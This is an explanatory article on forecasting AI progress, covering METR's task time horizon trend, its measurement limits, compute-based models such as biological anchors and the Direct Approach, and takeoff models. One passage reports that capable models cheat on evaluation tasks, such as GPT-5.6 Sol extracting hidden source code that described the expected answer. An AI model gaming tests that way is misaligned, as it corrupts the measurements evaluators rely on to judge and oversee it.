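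The trend in task time horizon has been steadier than the explanations offered for it, but its slope has changed. At a doubling every seven months, the time horizon grows 3.3-fold in a year, a third of the recent pace. Extrapolation can't predict such a change, and the forecaster must decide which years to fit. A fit to models released since 2024 captures a recent acceleration but rests on few data points, while a fit to every model since 2019 gives a stable estimate of a rate that may no longer apply. Choosing between them requires a view about what changed, so curve fitting also relies on an explanation.

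Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, found acceleration on three measures in *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. Epoch's explanation is that those fields are easy targets for reinforcement learning because a computer can check answers automatically. Progress had not visibly accelerated on another benchmark, WeirdML V2, though Epoch had only about a year of earlier data to compare against. If Epoch's explanation is right, the recent faster trend applies to work with checkable answers and may overstate progress elsewhere.

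### Exponential growth or the start of an S-curve

Most things that grow exponentially eventually slow down, as the SIR epidemic did. Critics of the METR trend can make the same point about AI: the task time horizon may be on the lower half of an S-curve. The simplest S-curve adds one parameter, a ceiling K:

$$h(t) = \frac{K}{1 + \left(\frac{K}{h_0} - 1\right)2^{-t/d}}$$

Here h₀ is today's task time horizon, and d is the doubling time while h is far below the ceiling. The table compares three scenarios, all with a horizon of 12 hours today and d set to 130.8 days.

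| Months from today | No ceiling | Ceiling of 1,000 hours | Ceiling of 100 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| −12 | 1.7 hours | 1.8 hours | 1.9 hours |
| 0 | 12 hours | 12 hours | 12 hours |
| 12 | 83 hours | 78 hours | 49 hours |
| 24 | 576 hours | 368 hours | 87 hours |

The three curves differed by about 10% a year ago, but two years from now they will differ more than sixfold. The 10% gap is far smaller than METR's uncertainty about any one model, which is often a factor of two in each direction.

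METR uses an exponential because it fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, a curve that rises to infinity at a finite date. METR rejects the S-curve because it has seen no sign of slowing, and because fitting an S-curve to its left side alone lets tiny differences in the data produce very different ceilings. The second reason is sound, and Melikechi and colleagues found the same problem with epidemics, where early data determined the growth rate and little else. But data too limited to locate a ceiling also cannot rule one out, and the exponential is only the simplest of many curves that fit.

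Later data can still rule out particular ceilings. An S-curve stops accelerating when it reaches half its ceiling. If that had happened at Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025 and METR measured at 5 hours 20 minutes, the ceiling would have been 10 hours 40 minutes. Opus 4.6 exceeded that two and a half months later on METR's central estimate, though not at the lower end of its interval. By November 2026 the leading models were at about a working week, nearly four times that ceiling. A ceiling in the hundreds or thousands of hours is still compatible with all of METR's measurements.

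Nobody has a number for AI that caps growth the way population size caps an epidemic in the SIR model. Tasks can be arbitrarily long, so the measure itself sets no limit. If growth slows, it will probably be because inputs grow more slowly, so some forecasters adjust the trend for expected compute growth.

### Running out of hard tasks

METR can measure a task time horizon well only when its suite contains many tasks shorter and many tasks longer than that horizon. The January 2026 suite had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, none longer than about 30 hours, and METR had timed people on only five of them. That suite was already nearly saturated when METR wrote its *February 2026 progress report*. Since May 2026, METR has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

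When a model's time horizon is close to the length of the longest tasks in the suite, the estimate depends on the shape of the fitted curve and on the model's results on the easiest tasks. Alexander Barry showed this in a March 2026 research note for METR. Opus 4.6 occasionally failed tasks that take a person a few minutes. A logistic curve can fit such failures only with a gentle slope, which makes it fall to 50% at a longer task length. When Barry changed the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its estimated time horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the changed data showed better performance.

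Capable models also pass some tasks by cheating. In June 2026, METR found that its measurement of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how METR detected and scored cheating, such as when the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

The November 2026 suite includes much longer tasks, but most of their human times are estimates. According to Faisal, METR also added a few tasks that call for judgment and have no automatic check. One was to design an AI evaluation that METR could use in its own research. METR's staff judged none of the results good enough to use, although Claude Opus 5.5 came "borderline above the bar" on a task where every model had been clearly below it a year earlier. There are too few of these results to support a trend line, so the trend METR extrapolates describes the work that is easiest to score.

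The problem also affects tests outside METR's suite. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* describes tests of how well models work without first writing out their reasoning. GPT-6 Astra came so close to passing all of them that its estimated time horizon ranged from eight minutes to an hour. Even the low end exceeds the same project's median forecast of seven minutes for 2028.

### A shaky level and a steadier slope

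Barry tried a range of reasonable changes to METR's analysis. Most of them lowered the estimates for recent models:

| Change to the analysis | Effect on the 50% task time horizon |
|---|---|
| Leave out the tasks that are publicly available | Opus 4.6 falls 40%, from 12 hours to 7.2 |
| Use other reasonable curve shapes | Recent models fall by up to 35% |
| Correct for noise in the human times | Leading models fall by perhaps 30%, with 0% to 60% plausible |
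| Cap every task length at eight hours | Recent models fall by 10% to 15% |

Nearly all of the 40% drop came from RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks that makes up only five of the 228 tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them, and Barry suspects that the drop mainly reflects how much a few tasks can move the result. He considers the choice of tasks a larger source of uncertainty than any statistical decision. The human times are also noisy. About 80% of individual experts' times fall within a factor of three of the task's true length, and 80% of the estimates fall within a factor of four.

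These errors affect the doubling time much less. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data with the uncertainty in human times included. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would shift the task time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Accounting for people's failed attempts raised the time horizons by 28% to 47%.

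If METR's human times are all 2.3 times too long, every point on the logarithmic chart sits 1.2 doublings too high, but the slope of the line stays the same. At a doubling time of 130.8 days, the forecaster would expect each milestone about five months too early, no matter how far ahead the forecast reaches.

An error that varies with task length would change the trend's slope. METR's stronger experts may have taken on the harder tasks, a possibility ErnestScribbler could not test. If so, their fast times would make long tasks look shorter than they are, and true growth would be faster than METR reports. Barry expects the opposite bias, because the longest tasks in a noisy set are likely to be ones whose length METR overestimated. The slope is therefore most uncertain for long tasks, where METR relies increasingly on estimated task lengths.

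### What a tenfold increase means

METR's curve assumes that difficulty for an AI rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time. Going from three minutes to 30 would then be exactly as hard as going from 30 minutes to five hours. In October 2026 Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested that assumption on METR's 228 tasks and 26 AIs. They replaced the logarithm with a flexible function f that can only rise or stay level, and that is the same for every AI:

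$$\log\frac{p_j(t)}{1 - p_j(t)} = \alpha_j - \beta f(\log_2 t)$$

The parameter α is the ability of AI j, and f converts human time into difficulty. A second version of the model also gives each task its own difficulty and accounts for similarities between tasks and for the tendency of repeated attempts at a task to end the same way. In 83% of cases, an AI either passed every attempt at a task or failed every attempt, compared with about 60% if the attempts were independent.

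To compare the models, Nguyen and Fithian split the task families into five groups, predicted each group from the other four, and scored the predictions with proper scoring rules. Both of their models had better average scores than the best version of METR's model on all twelve measures. Most of the gain came from AIs with task time horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For the strongest AIs, the three models gave nearly the same curves, so the reanalysis does not settle how capable the latest systems are.

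The fitted f is close to a straight line except between about two and 30 minutes, where it is nearly flat. An AI therefore needs a much smaller gain in ability for the tenfold step from three minutes to 30 than for the one from 30 minutes to five hours. The GPT-4 generation was in the flat range, so the jumps on METR's chart from those years are hard to interpret.

Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth. When they rescaled their ability estimates and plotted them instead of hours, the points almost exactly matched METR's originals (R² = 0.996). A forecaster can therefore read METR's line as a steady rise in ability on these tasks, with hours as approximate labels.

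The labels matter again when the forecast goes beyond the range of the data. Nobody knows the shape of f beyond 30 hours. If f is flat between a week and a month, the task time horizon will jump across that range while ability grows at its usual pace. If f is steep there, the task time horizon will stall, and AI progress will appear to have slowed. The forecast that the task time horizon will reach a working month in 11 to 25 months assumes that f continues in a straight line, which cannot be checked by fitting shorter tasks.

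Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, argues that calling progress exponential requires a scale on which each unit always represents the same amount of improvement, just as each degree Celsius represents the same change in temperature. No measure of AI capability has this property, so real capability could be growing faster or slower than any chart shows. This argument undermines statements such as "AI is getting twice as capable every four months". It is less of a problem for a forecast with a defined outcome, such as when an AI will complete half of the month-long software tasks in a named suite, because anyone can check that without a scale for general capability.

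### The Epoch index, office work and revenue

Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks into one scale. Like Nguyen and Fithian's model, it estimates each AI's ability and each test's difficulty together. It drops the link to human time, so Epoch can include tests that nobody has timed people on. As a result, its scores have no plain meaning, unlike a measure such as "eight hours of human work."

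An index of this kind shows changes of pace clearly. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* used the Epoch index to compare the company's recent progress with an earlier period. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that METR found capabilities had advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. Extrapolating the earlier trend would have predicted about half the progress that followed.

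Forecasters also convert index scores into hours to estimate task time horizons for models METR has not measured. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares such conversions with OpenAI's and Google's data on work their own staff gave to AI. At an 80% success rate, the converted figures were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. The comparison depends on the conversion, which extends METR's scale into a range where METR considers its measurements unreliable. Even so, a gap that large is hard to attribute to statistical error alone. METR expects some gap because its tasks are designed to be self-contained and clearly specified, and it has found that AI agents do worse on messier work and when people judge the whole result instead of running automatic tests.

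For a forecaster, the size of the gap matters less than whether it is constant. If AI systems could always handle office tasks one thirty-third as long as the benchmark suggests, office work would lag the benchmark by about five doublings, or 18 months at the current pace. Naam finds that the gap is widening. Between June and October 2026, OpenAI's internal figure grew much more slowly than extrapolations of METR's trend predicted. If that continues, forecasters can't predict useful work by adding a fixed delay to the benchmark trend. But four months of data from one company are too little to establish a separate trend.

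Forecasters can also extrapolate AI companies' revenue instead of benchmark scores, fitting a line to its logarithm as METR does with task length. Customers pay for AI that helps with their actual work, however messy, and revenue does not saturate as test scores do. But revenue also depends on prices, data centre capacity and how quickly firms change their habits. If competition halves the price of a model, revenue can fall while capability rises.

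Revenue also has a ceiling that an extrapolation of past revenue would not reveal. A hypothetical industry with annual revenue of $50 billion that triples every year would reach about $109 trillion a year after seven years, roughly the output of the world economy. The tripling must stop before then unless AI makes the economy grow much faster.

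## AI forecasts built on compute, algorithms and investment

A fitted trend doesn't show how long the growth behind it will last. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) used the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index to put 38 benchmarks on one scale. They extended the trend to October 2028 and got a task time horizon of about 17 weeks, but called this forecast naive because it ignored the trend's drivers, which might slow.

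An input model projects the drivers themselves, so a forecaster can ask what would happen if, for example, investment stopped growing.

### Tasks that AI cannot do yet

Extrapolation also needs a trend to start from. In *What AI can currently do is not the story*, an essay for Epoch AI, Erdil (2025) grants that extending a trend is often the more reliable method for tasks that AI already does at some minimal level. But he argues that for tasks AI cannot do at all, forecasters should reason from the resources a task requires. He cites a 2016 *Harvard Business Review* table of what AI could and could not do. It did not mention programming, mathematics, image generation or question answering, the abilities that seemed most important nine years later.

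His alternative starts from the amount of computation the human brain uses, which is enough for human-level intelligence. The brain performs roughly 10¹⁵ FLOP (floating-point operations, such as one addition or multiplication) a second, or about 10²⁴ over the first 30 years of life. AI developers passed that total in a single training run around 2023, so Erdil concludes that they still lack an algorithm as good as the brain's. Evolution produced that algorithm using less than 10⁴⁵ FLOP, a limit he takes from thermodynamics. Developers had by then used perhaps 10³⁰ at most. If the search for such an algorithm is equally likely to succeed at each order of magnitude between those figures, a thousandfold increase in compute by 2030 would cover three of the fifteen orders, a 20% chance. He halves this to 10% to allow for errors in the model, then adds that the true figure should be higher, because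 developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more compute.

The 20% figure depends entirely on the assumption that every order of magnitude is equally likely, which no data support or contradict. Most of Erdil's examples of failed extrapolation are also judgments about which tasks resemble the ones AI can already do, rather than fitted trend lines. METR's trend line has run from two-second tasks to week-long ones, most of which no AI could do when the series began. His argument is stronger for work such as robotics, which lacked good benchmarks and where AI systems performed so poorly that a straight line might put success decades or centuries away.

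### Biological anchors

Cotra's *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020) forecasts when a developer could afford the computation to train transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra estimated how much compute the training would take with 2020 algorithms, and then how much a developer could afford in each later year.

Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* sets out her reasons for concentrating on compute. It is easy to measure, and many methods that succeeded after 2010 had existed for decades before researchers had enough computing power to make them work. To estimate the requirement, she asked how much computation had "trained" the human brain, and gave six answers. She called them biological anchors and weighted them by plausibility:

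| Anchor | Basis of the estimate | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Computation by one brain from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short | Brain-scale network, feedback within about 17 minutes | 10³² | 15% |
| Genome | As many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium | Feedback within about 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
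| Neural network, long | Feedback within about 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Evolution | Computation by all animals with neurons since the first | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

The remaining 10% covers the possibility that all six anchors are far too low. The three neural network anchors differ in how much experience it takes to tell whether a change to the AI has improved it. If the effect of a change shows up only after months, evaluating each change takes months of data. Cotra considered the amount of experience needed her largest source of uncertainty. She gave the lifetime anchor little weight, partly because human technology is usually less efficient than nature.

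For the second half of the calculation, she assumed that algorithmic efficiency doubles every two to three years and that the price of computation halves every 2.5 years. From 2025, spending on the largest training run doubles every two years. Each trend has a ceiling. Spending, for example, stops at 1% of the GDP of the largest economy. With 2.5 years for algorithms, the combined growth in affordable effective compute is

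$$2^{1/2.5} \times 2^{1/2.5} \times 2^{1/2} \approx 2.5 \text{ times a year}$$

At that pace, a tenfold increase takes about 2.6 years unless growth reaches a ceiling. The thirteen orders of magnitude between the lifetime and evolution anchors would therefore take about 33 years to cover. The full calculation gave an 8% chance of transformative AI before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. The median was 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision.

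The growth rate affects the forecast date more than the anchors do, although critics concentrated on how strange the anchors were. A tenfold error in the compute requirement moves the date by 2.6 years. If effective compute grows tenfold a year instead of 2.5-fold, the same thirteen orders of magnitude take 13 years instead of 33. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* notes that keeping only the most plausible anchor, a human brain with feedback over hours to days, barely changes the result. Effective compute grew much faster than Cotra projected, mainly because of algorithms, the component she had researched least.

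One reader of Cotra's draft compared her framework to a climate model, and trend extrapolation to extending the temperature record. The comparison is fair for her calculation of available compute, since spending, prices and efficiency do determine effective compute. It is too generous to her estimate of the compute required, which relies on an analogy between a brain's computation and an AI's training, whereas climate models use tested physics.

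### The Direct Approach

Epoch AI tried to replace the analogy with a measurement. Its method, which *A proposed method for forecasting transformative AI* (2023) introduced, takes the requirement from a scaling law, a formula for how a language model's prediction error falls as its size and training data grow. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* uses a law that DeepMind researchers fitted in 2022:

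$$L = L_0 + \frac{306}{N^{0.34}} + \frac{411}{D^{0.28}}$$

L is the average error in predicting the next token (a word or part of a word), N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. L₀ is the error that even a perfect predictor would make, because text is partly unpredictable. The excess, L − L₀, determines how quickly an ideal judge could tell the AI's writing from a person's. Epoch then assumes that if an expert can't tell an AI's scientific papers from a scientist's, the AI is as competent as the scientist, and that such an AI would be transformative.

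An ideal judge needs about ln 9 ≈ 2.2 units of evidence to be 90% sure that an AI wrote a text, and each token supplies L − L₀ units on average, where L − L₀ is the AI's excess error. Epoch's central guess is that people need 53 times as much text. A typical scientific paper has about 5,600 tokens, so an AI that fools an expert for a whole paper must fool an ideal judge for about 106 tokens. Its excess error can then be at most 2.2/106 ≈ 0.021. Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes roughly 6ND FLOP, and the smallest training run that reaches this error takes about 2 × 10³⁰ FLOP.

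The result is extremely sensitive to the guesses about the judge, which came from a poll of Epoch's own staff. The minimum training compute rises with the 6.5th power of the text length, since 1/0.34 + 1/0.28 ≈ 6.5, so doubling the text that the AI must get past an ideal judge multiplies the compute by about 90. Epoch's 15th and 85th percentiles for the human slowdown factor, 9.8 and 290, differ by a factor of 30, which changes the compute requirement by more than nine orders of magnitude. The method also relies on the scaling law holding far beyond the range that DeepMind measured, as Convergence Analysis' *Now THIS is forecasting* points out.

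Epoch regards the requirement as an upper bound, because developers may find a cheaper way to automate science than imitating scientists' writing. It therefore lowers the estimate, moving it two-sevenths of the way towards 10²⁵ FLOP on a logarithmic scale. In the example above, 2 × 10³⁰ becomes about 6 × 10²⁸. The rest resembles Cotra's calculation. In each simulated future, transformative AI arrives in the first year when

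$$A_t \times I_t \times F_t > T$$

where A is algorithmic efficiency, I the dollars spent on the largest training run, F the FLOP per dollar and T the requirement. Spending flattens as it approaches a ceiling, which Epoch sets at 0.0137% to 1.46% of world output, or roughly $16 billion to $1.7 trillion at the 2023 level.

The Direct Approach model's median forecast for transformative AI has moved several years earlier. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* gives a median of 2036 with the defaults of May 2023, Convergence Analysis reported 2033 a year later, and Epoch's own page gives 2029. Over this period Epoch revised its growth rates for investment and algorithms and changed how it lowers the upper bound, but kept the same basic structure. The XPT article also reports results using inputs from forecasters in a tournament on existential risk. With inputs from the superforecasters,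 who have strong records on earlier questions, the model gave a 53% chance of transformative AI by 2070, while their own direct answer was 3.75%. The superforecasters evidently did not accept the reasoning that connects the inputs to the outcome, or had never worked it through.

### From compute growth to time-horizon growth

Whitfill and colleagues avoid having to guess a requirement. They ask how METR's task time horizon would respond if compute grew more slowly. Their model has two equations:

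$$Y = F(AC), \qquad \frac{dA}{dt} = k\,A^{1-\beta}E^{\lambda}$$

Y is the task time horizon, C is training compute, A is algorithmic efficiency and k is a constant. E is experimental compute, the computing power researchers use to test ideas. The second equation comes from economists' models of how research produces ideas. In it, λ sets how much extra experiments help, and a positive β makes each further percentage gain in A harder to find as A rises.

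Dividing the second equation by A gives the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency, g_A = kA^(−β)E^λ. Suppose E grows at a steady rate. If A lags behind, the right-hand side rises and A speeds up; if A runs ahead, it slows down. The growth rate settles where the two effects balance, at βg_A = λg_E, so

$$g_A = \frac{\lambda}{\beta}\,g_E$$

Algorithmic progress thus ends up proportional to the growth of experimental compute. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that, at recent growth rates, any adjustment is half complete within months.

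Next, they differentiate the logarithm of the first equation. Let η be the percentage increase in the time horizon from 1% more training compute, with algorithms held fixed. Then

$$g_Y = \eta\,(g_C + g_A) = \eta\left(g_C + \frac{\lambda}{\beta}\,g_E\right)$$

If training and experimental compute keep the same shares of total research compute, both grow at its rate g, and

$$g_Y = \eta\left(1 + \frac{\lambda}{\beta}\right) g$$

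From 2019 to 2025 both g_Y and g were roughly constant, so η must have been roughly constant too, which requires F to be a power law, Y ∝ (AC)^η. If the power law continues to hold, the growth rate of the time horizon will stay proportional to the growth rate of compute. Halving compute growth would then lengthen a seven-month doubling time to 14 months, and the 3.8 doublings from a 12-hour task to a working month would take 53 months instead of 27.

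Whitfill and colleagues estimate η at about 0.45, so doubling the time horizon takes roughly 4.6 times as much effective compute. A seven-month doubling time implies that effective compute grew about 14-fold a year. Training compute grew about fourfold a year, which leaves around 3.5-fold for algorithms. Their 95% interval for algorithmic growth is 2-fold to 37-fold.

### The Llama and Qwen test

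The power law can be checked within a family of AI models that share the same algorithms and differ mainly in size. A plot of log time horizon against log training compute should be a straight line for each family, with the same slope for all of them. Whitfill and colleagues used Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. METR ran the Llama models on its own tasks, though less carefully than usual, and the other time horizons are estimates from benchmark scores. One shared slope explained 90.6% of the variation within each family.

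The points levelled off for the largest models, possibly because Meta trained all its Llama sizes on the same body of text, which gave the largest too little data for its size. After Whitfill and colleagues adjusted for this, R² rose to 0.949. A curve that flattens as compute grows fitted slightly better, with an R² of 0.972.

They do not consider the test decisive. It covers two families across about four orders of magnitude of compute, and any other theory with a constant η would also pass. It also holds algorithms fixed by design, so it provides no evidence about the second equation, in which algorithmic progress slows when compute does.

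### Month-long tasks in 2033

Whitfill and colleagues used OpenAI's projection of its computing costs up to 2030, as reported by *The Information*, and assumed that computation would keep getting cheaper at the 2018–2025 rate. On these assumptions, compute grows at close to its past pace until about 2028 and more slowly afterwards. AI systems reach month-long tasks at 50% reliability in 2033, compared with 2029 if the old trend continues. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the remaining growth comes after the slowdown begins.

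With the declining slope, the delay for week-long tasks grows from two years to seven. Neither delay occurred, since the leading AI systems reached tasks of about a working week by November 2026, earlier than even an uninterrupted seven-month trend implied.

The forecast also assumes, as Whitfill and colleagues state openly, that experimental compute is the only input to algorithmic research, so neither more researchers nor better ones can speed it up. This rules out a software-only acceleration, in which AI systems improve their own algorithms faster and faster on a fixed stock of chips. An appendix adds human researchers, but not AI ones, to the equation. If OpenAI's staff kept growing about 1.6-fold a year, halving compute growth would cut time-horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. The 2033 date is therefore what the epidemic hubs would call a projection, conditional on compute following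 OpenAI's plan and on research by AI systems not easing the limit that compute sets on algorithmic progress.

### What the models count as an input

The table adds the estimate of effective compute growth by Genewein and colleagues, which has no final step from compute to a date.

| | Biological anchors | Direct Approach | Whitfill and colleagues | Genewein and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Price halves every 2.5 years, levelling off after a millionfold fall | Trend in chip speed plus gains from specialised chips, with a ceiling | FLOP per dollar improves at the 2018–2025 rate | 1.5× a year |
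| Investment | Doubles every two years from 2025, up to 1% of the largest economy's GDP | Grows from a $61 million run in 2023 to a ceiling set by world output | OpenAI's projection to 2030, then constant growth | 2.5× a year |
| Algorithmic efficiency | Doubles every two to three years, with a ceiling | Trend from computer vision, adjusted, with a ceiling | Follows experimental compute | 3× a year |
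| Data | Affects the requirement through the length of feedback | A term in the scaling law, with no limit on supply | No separate term | No separate term |
| Link to capability | Brain analogies | Scaling law and a human judge | Power law fitted to METR's data | None |

The largest practical difference between these forecasts comes from how they treat algorithms. Genewein and colleagues estimate that even if investment stopped growing, the cost of running a fixed AI workload would fall at least fourfold a year, because chips and algorithms would keep improving. At a fourfold rate, work that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years. In Whitfill and colleagues' equations, the same stall in investment would also slow algorithmic progress. Suppose algorithms improve 3.5-fold a year when compute grows fourfold. If compute grew only 1.5-fold, algorithms would improve about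 1.4-fold, and effective compute would grow about 2.2-fold a year, rather than the 5.25-fold it would reach if algorithms kept their old pace. Running costs may respond differently from training costs, but a forecaster who multiplies independent trends will predict a milder slowdown than one who links them.

### Data inside the algorithm term

Algorithmic efficiency covers anything that lowers the compute needed for a given performance, including better training data. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026) suggests that data may account for much of the measured gain in efficiency. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 appeared almost six years apart. If efficiency had grown tenfold a year, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times more efficient, which is hard to attribute to design because the two models' designs are fairly similar.

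Forecasts that count gains from data as algorithmic progress hide what the data costs. Leading developers spend billions of dollars on data, including simulated environments for reinforcement learning. If that spending levelled off or good data ran short, "algorithmic" progress would slow, and forecasters could not foresee this from compute figures.

It also blurs the difference between reproducing a level of performance and reaching it first. In distillation, developers train a small model on the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's abilities with about 3% of its training compute. Distillation greatly reduces the compute needed to reproduce a known level of performance, but someone must already have trained the larger model. A forecaster who applies the same efficiency gain to a level nobody has reached will expect it too soon. Developers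 also select data that resembles the tasks they want their models to do well, so the gain may not extend to other tasks.

Modellers could include a separate trend for data. The reader who compared Cotra's framework with a climate model suggested raising the compute requirement and replacing the algorithm trend with one for data collection. Genewein and colleagues think developers may overcome a data shortage by training AI on data it generates through its own actions, in simulations and in the real world. Producing data would then partly be another use of compute.

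Epoch's essay gives a best guess of tenfold a year for software progress, including data, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 50-fold. Across that interval, a millionfold increase in effective compute would take between 2.6 and 6.6 years if training compute grows fourfold a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) measures something slightly different. It finds that the cost of running open models falls about threefold a year, excluding the effect of cheaper hardware.

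### Growth rates in late 2026

The estimates in this table all come from Epoch AI, most of them from its October and November 2026 updates:

| Input | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter, since 2024 | 2.5× |
| Total computing capacity of AI chips, latest year | 2.6× |
| Capacity to run AI agents, latest year | 4.6× |
| Anthropic's spending on compute | 4× |
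| OpenAI's spending on compute | 3× |
| Training compute of leading language models, since 2020 | 5× (4× to 6×) |

Epoch AI estimates that growth in chip sales has slowed from roughly sixfold in 2023. Some evidence points to a further slowdown since 2024, but it is not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations, since Nvidia had not recorded any sales of its new Rubin chips by July. The second and third rows differ because Epoch AI's *Data Insights* counts raw arithmetic in one and the work chips can do for AI agents in the other.

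Epoch AI puts Anthropic's compute and infrastructure costs at almost $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million for all of 2023. A company's computing power can grow faster than the world's total only if the company's share of that total rises. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, while the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025. A developer that started with 10% of the world's AI compute and grew fourfold a year, while the total grew 2.5-fold a year, would need all of it within five years. If the developer's growth then fell to 2.5-fold a year, a seven-month doubling time would lengthen to about 10.6 months under the proportional rule of Whitfill and colleagues.

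Developers also need the same chips to serve customers. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), demand for AI output appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply it. Spending on compute may therefore overstate how much goes into research and training.

So far, the time horizon has not followed compute as the rule predicts. METR's latest estimate of the doubling time is 3.6 months, about half the old one. If the rule held, research compute would have to grow about 15-fold a year, but Epoch estimates that developers' computing power and spending are growing threefold to fivefold a year. Better data and heavier use of reinforcement learning could explain the difference. So could AI systems speeding up the research itself, which none of these models represents.

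## AI forecasts that include AI's effect on its own development

AI companies use their own systems to write code and run experiments for the next generation of systems. If this speeds up research, better AI arrives sooner and speeds up research further. A forecaster who projects research labour from hiring plans alone omits this feedback. A trend line includes the feedback only to the extent that it has already steepened the trend.

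AI's effect on its own development speeds up progress, whereas the feedback in the SEIRb epidemic model slowed growth because rising deaths made people cautious. But each improvement in software makes the next one harder to find, and the tasks that AI can't do delay the rest of the work. Forecasters who model the feedback disagree mainly about how strong these two constraints are.

### The Full Takeoff Model

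Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, adds automation to Cotra's biological anchors. He asks how long it would take to get from AI that could automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could automate all of them, weighting each task by its economic value in 2020. A task counts as automatable only if organisations would profit from handing it to AI and could reorganise their work to do so within a year. He defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can perform essentially all of these tasks as well as a human professional.

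Davidson's best guess is that full automation takes 10,000 times as much effective compute as 20% automation (10³⁶ FLOP rather than 10³², using 2020 algorithms). He acknowledges that the evidence for this gap is weak. GPT-3 used about 300 times as much training compute as GPT-2, and he guesses that two more jumps of that size might cover the gap, making it about 100,000-fold. Comparisons of brain size and ability suggest a gap of about 100-fold. He considers anything from tenfold to a hundred-millionfold plausible.

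The model simulates progress across this gap in small time steps. At each step it multiplies software efficiency, FLOP per dollar and the money spent on the largest training run, and converts the product into the share of tasks that AI can automate. The automated work adds to software research, chip research and the rest of the economy, which raises all three factors in the next step. The model also assumes that investors respond once AI can automate 6% of tasks, so that human investment in chip research grows by 17% a year instead of 4%.

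Suppose AI takes over a share x of the tasks. People then concentrate on the remaining share, 1 − x. If AI keeps pace on its own tasks, output rises by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{1-x}$$

AI can do more than keep pace because developers can run many copies of it, and extra work on the automated tasks makes up for some of the shortage elsewhere. Davidson's best guess is that this could raise the gain to at most the cube of what it would be if AI only kept pace. Automating half the tasks would then multiply output by 2 to 8, and automating three-quarters would multiply it by 4 to 64.

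| Calculation | Time from 20% to 100% automation |
|---|---|
| Simple calculation, human investment only | 8 years |
| Full Takeoff Model without AI automation | 12 years |
| Full Takeoff Model with AI automation | 5 years |
| Median of simulations that vary the inputs | 3 years |

Comparing the second and third rows shows the effect of the feedback alone, which cuts the time from 12 years to 5. The simulations' median is shorter partly because many of them assume that AGI needs so little compute that there is no room for a 10,000-fold gap. The simulations' 10th and 90th percentiles are 0.8 and 12.5 years.

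The median date for AGI is 2043, ten years earlier than the biological anchors give for the same compute requirement, partly because the assumed budgets are larger. The online *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* gives a slightly later median for AGI, 2045, and a slightly longer median for the crossing, 3.6 years.

Davidson's model has no term for data and ignores delays in deploying new systems, but it does include the machines and equipment that neither people nor AI can replace. His "wild guess" is that unlimited AGI with no additional equipment would raise world output only about sixfold but progress in chip research about a hundredfold.

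### GATE and the wider economy

Davidson assumes how human investment will grow, while Epoch AI's *GATE* (Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, 2025) calculates investment inside the model. GATE has three connected parts. Spending on chips and research produces effective compute. Effective compute determines which tasks AI can automate and how many "digital workers" are available to do them. These workers, together with people, capital and natural resources, produce the world's output, and part of that output is reinvested in AI.

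In Epoch AI's model, an imaginary planner divides output between consumption and investment to maximise the present value of consumption over time. In the basic version, the planner knows in advance how much compute automation will need. Full automation is so valuable that the planner pays for it long before AI earns much. Investment in compute can exceed 10% of world output, about 50 times the level when the model was published. Even on conservative assumptions, effective compute is sufficient to automate most tasks within two decades. During automation, the economy grows 2 to 20 times as fast as its recent average of about 3% a year.

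Actual investors do not behave like this planner. With the default settings, it immediately spends 20% of world output on AI, nearly $20 trillion a year, which Epoch AI calls unrealistic. In another simulation Epoch AI reports, the best level of AI investment for 2025 was $25 trillion, 50 times the $500 billion commitment to OpenAI's Stargate project. Optional settings reduce investment by making the planner uncertain about how much compute is needed for automation, or by making it ignore some of the wider benefits of research.

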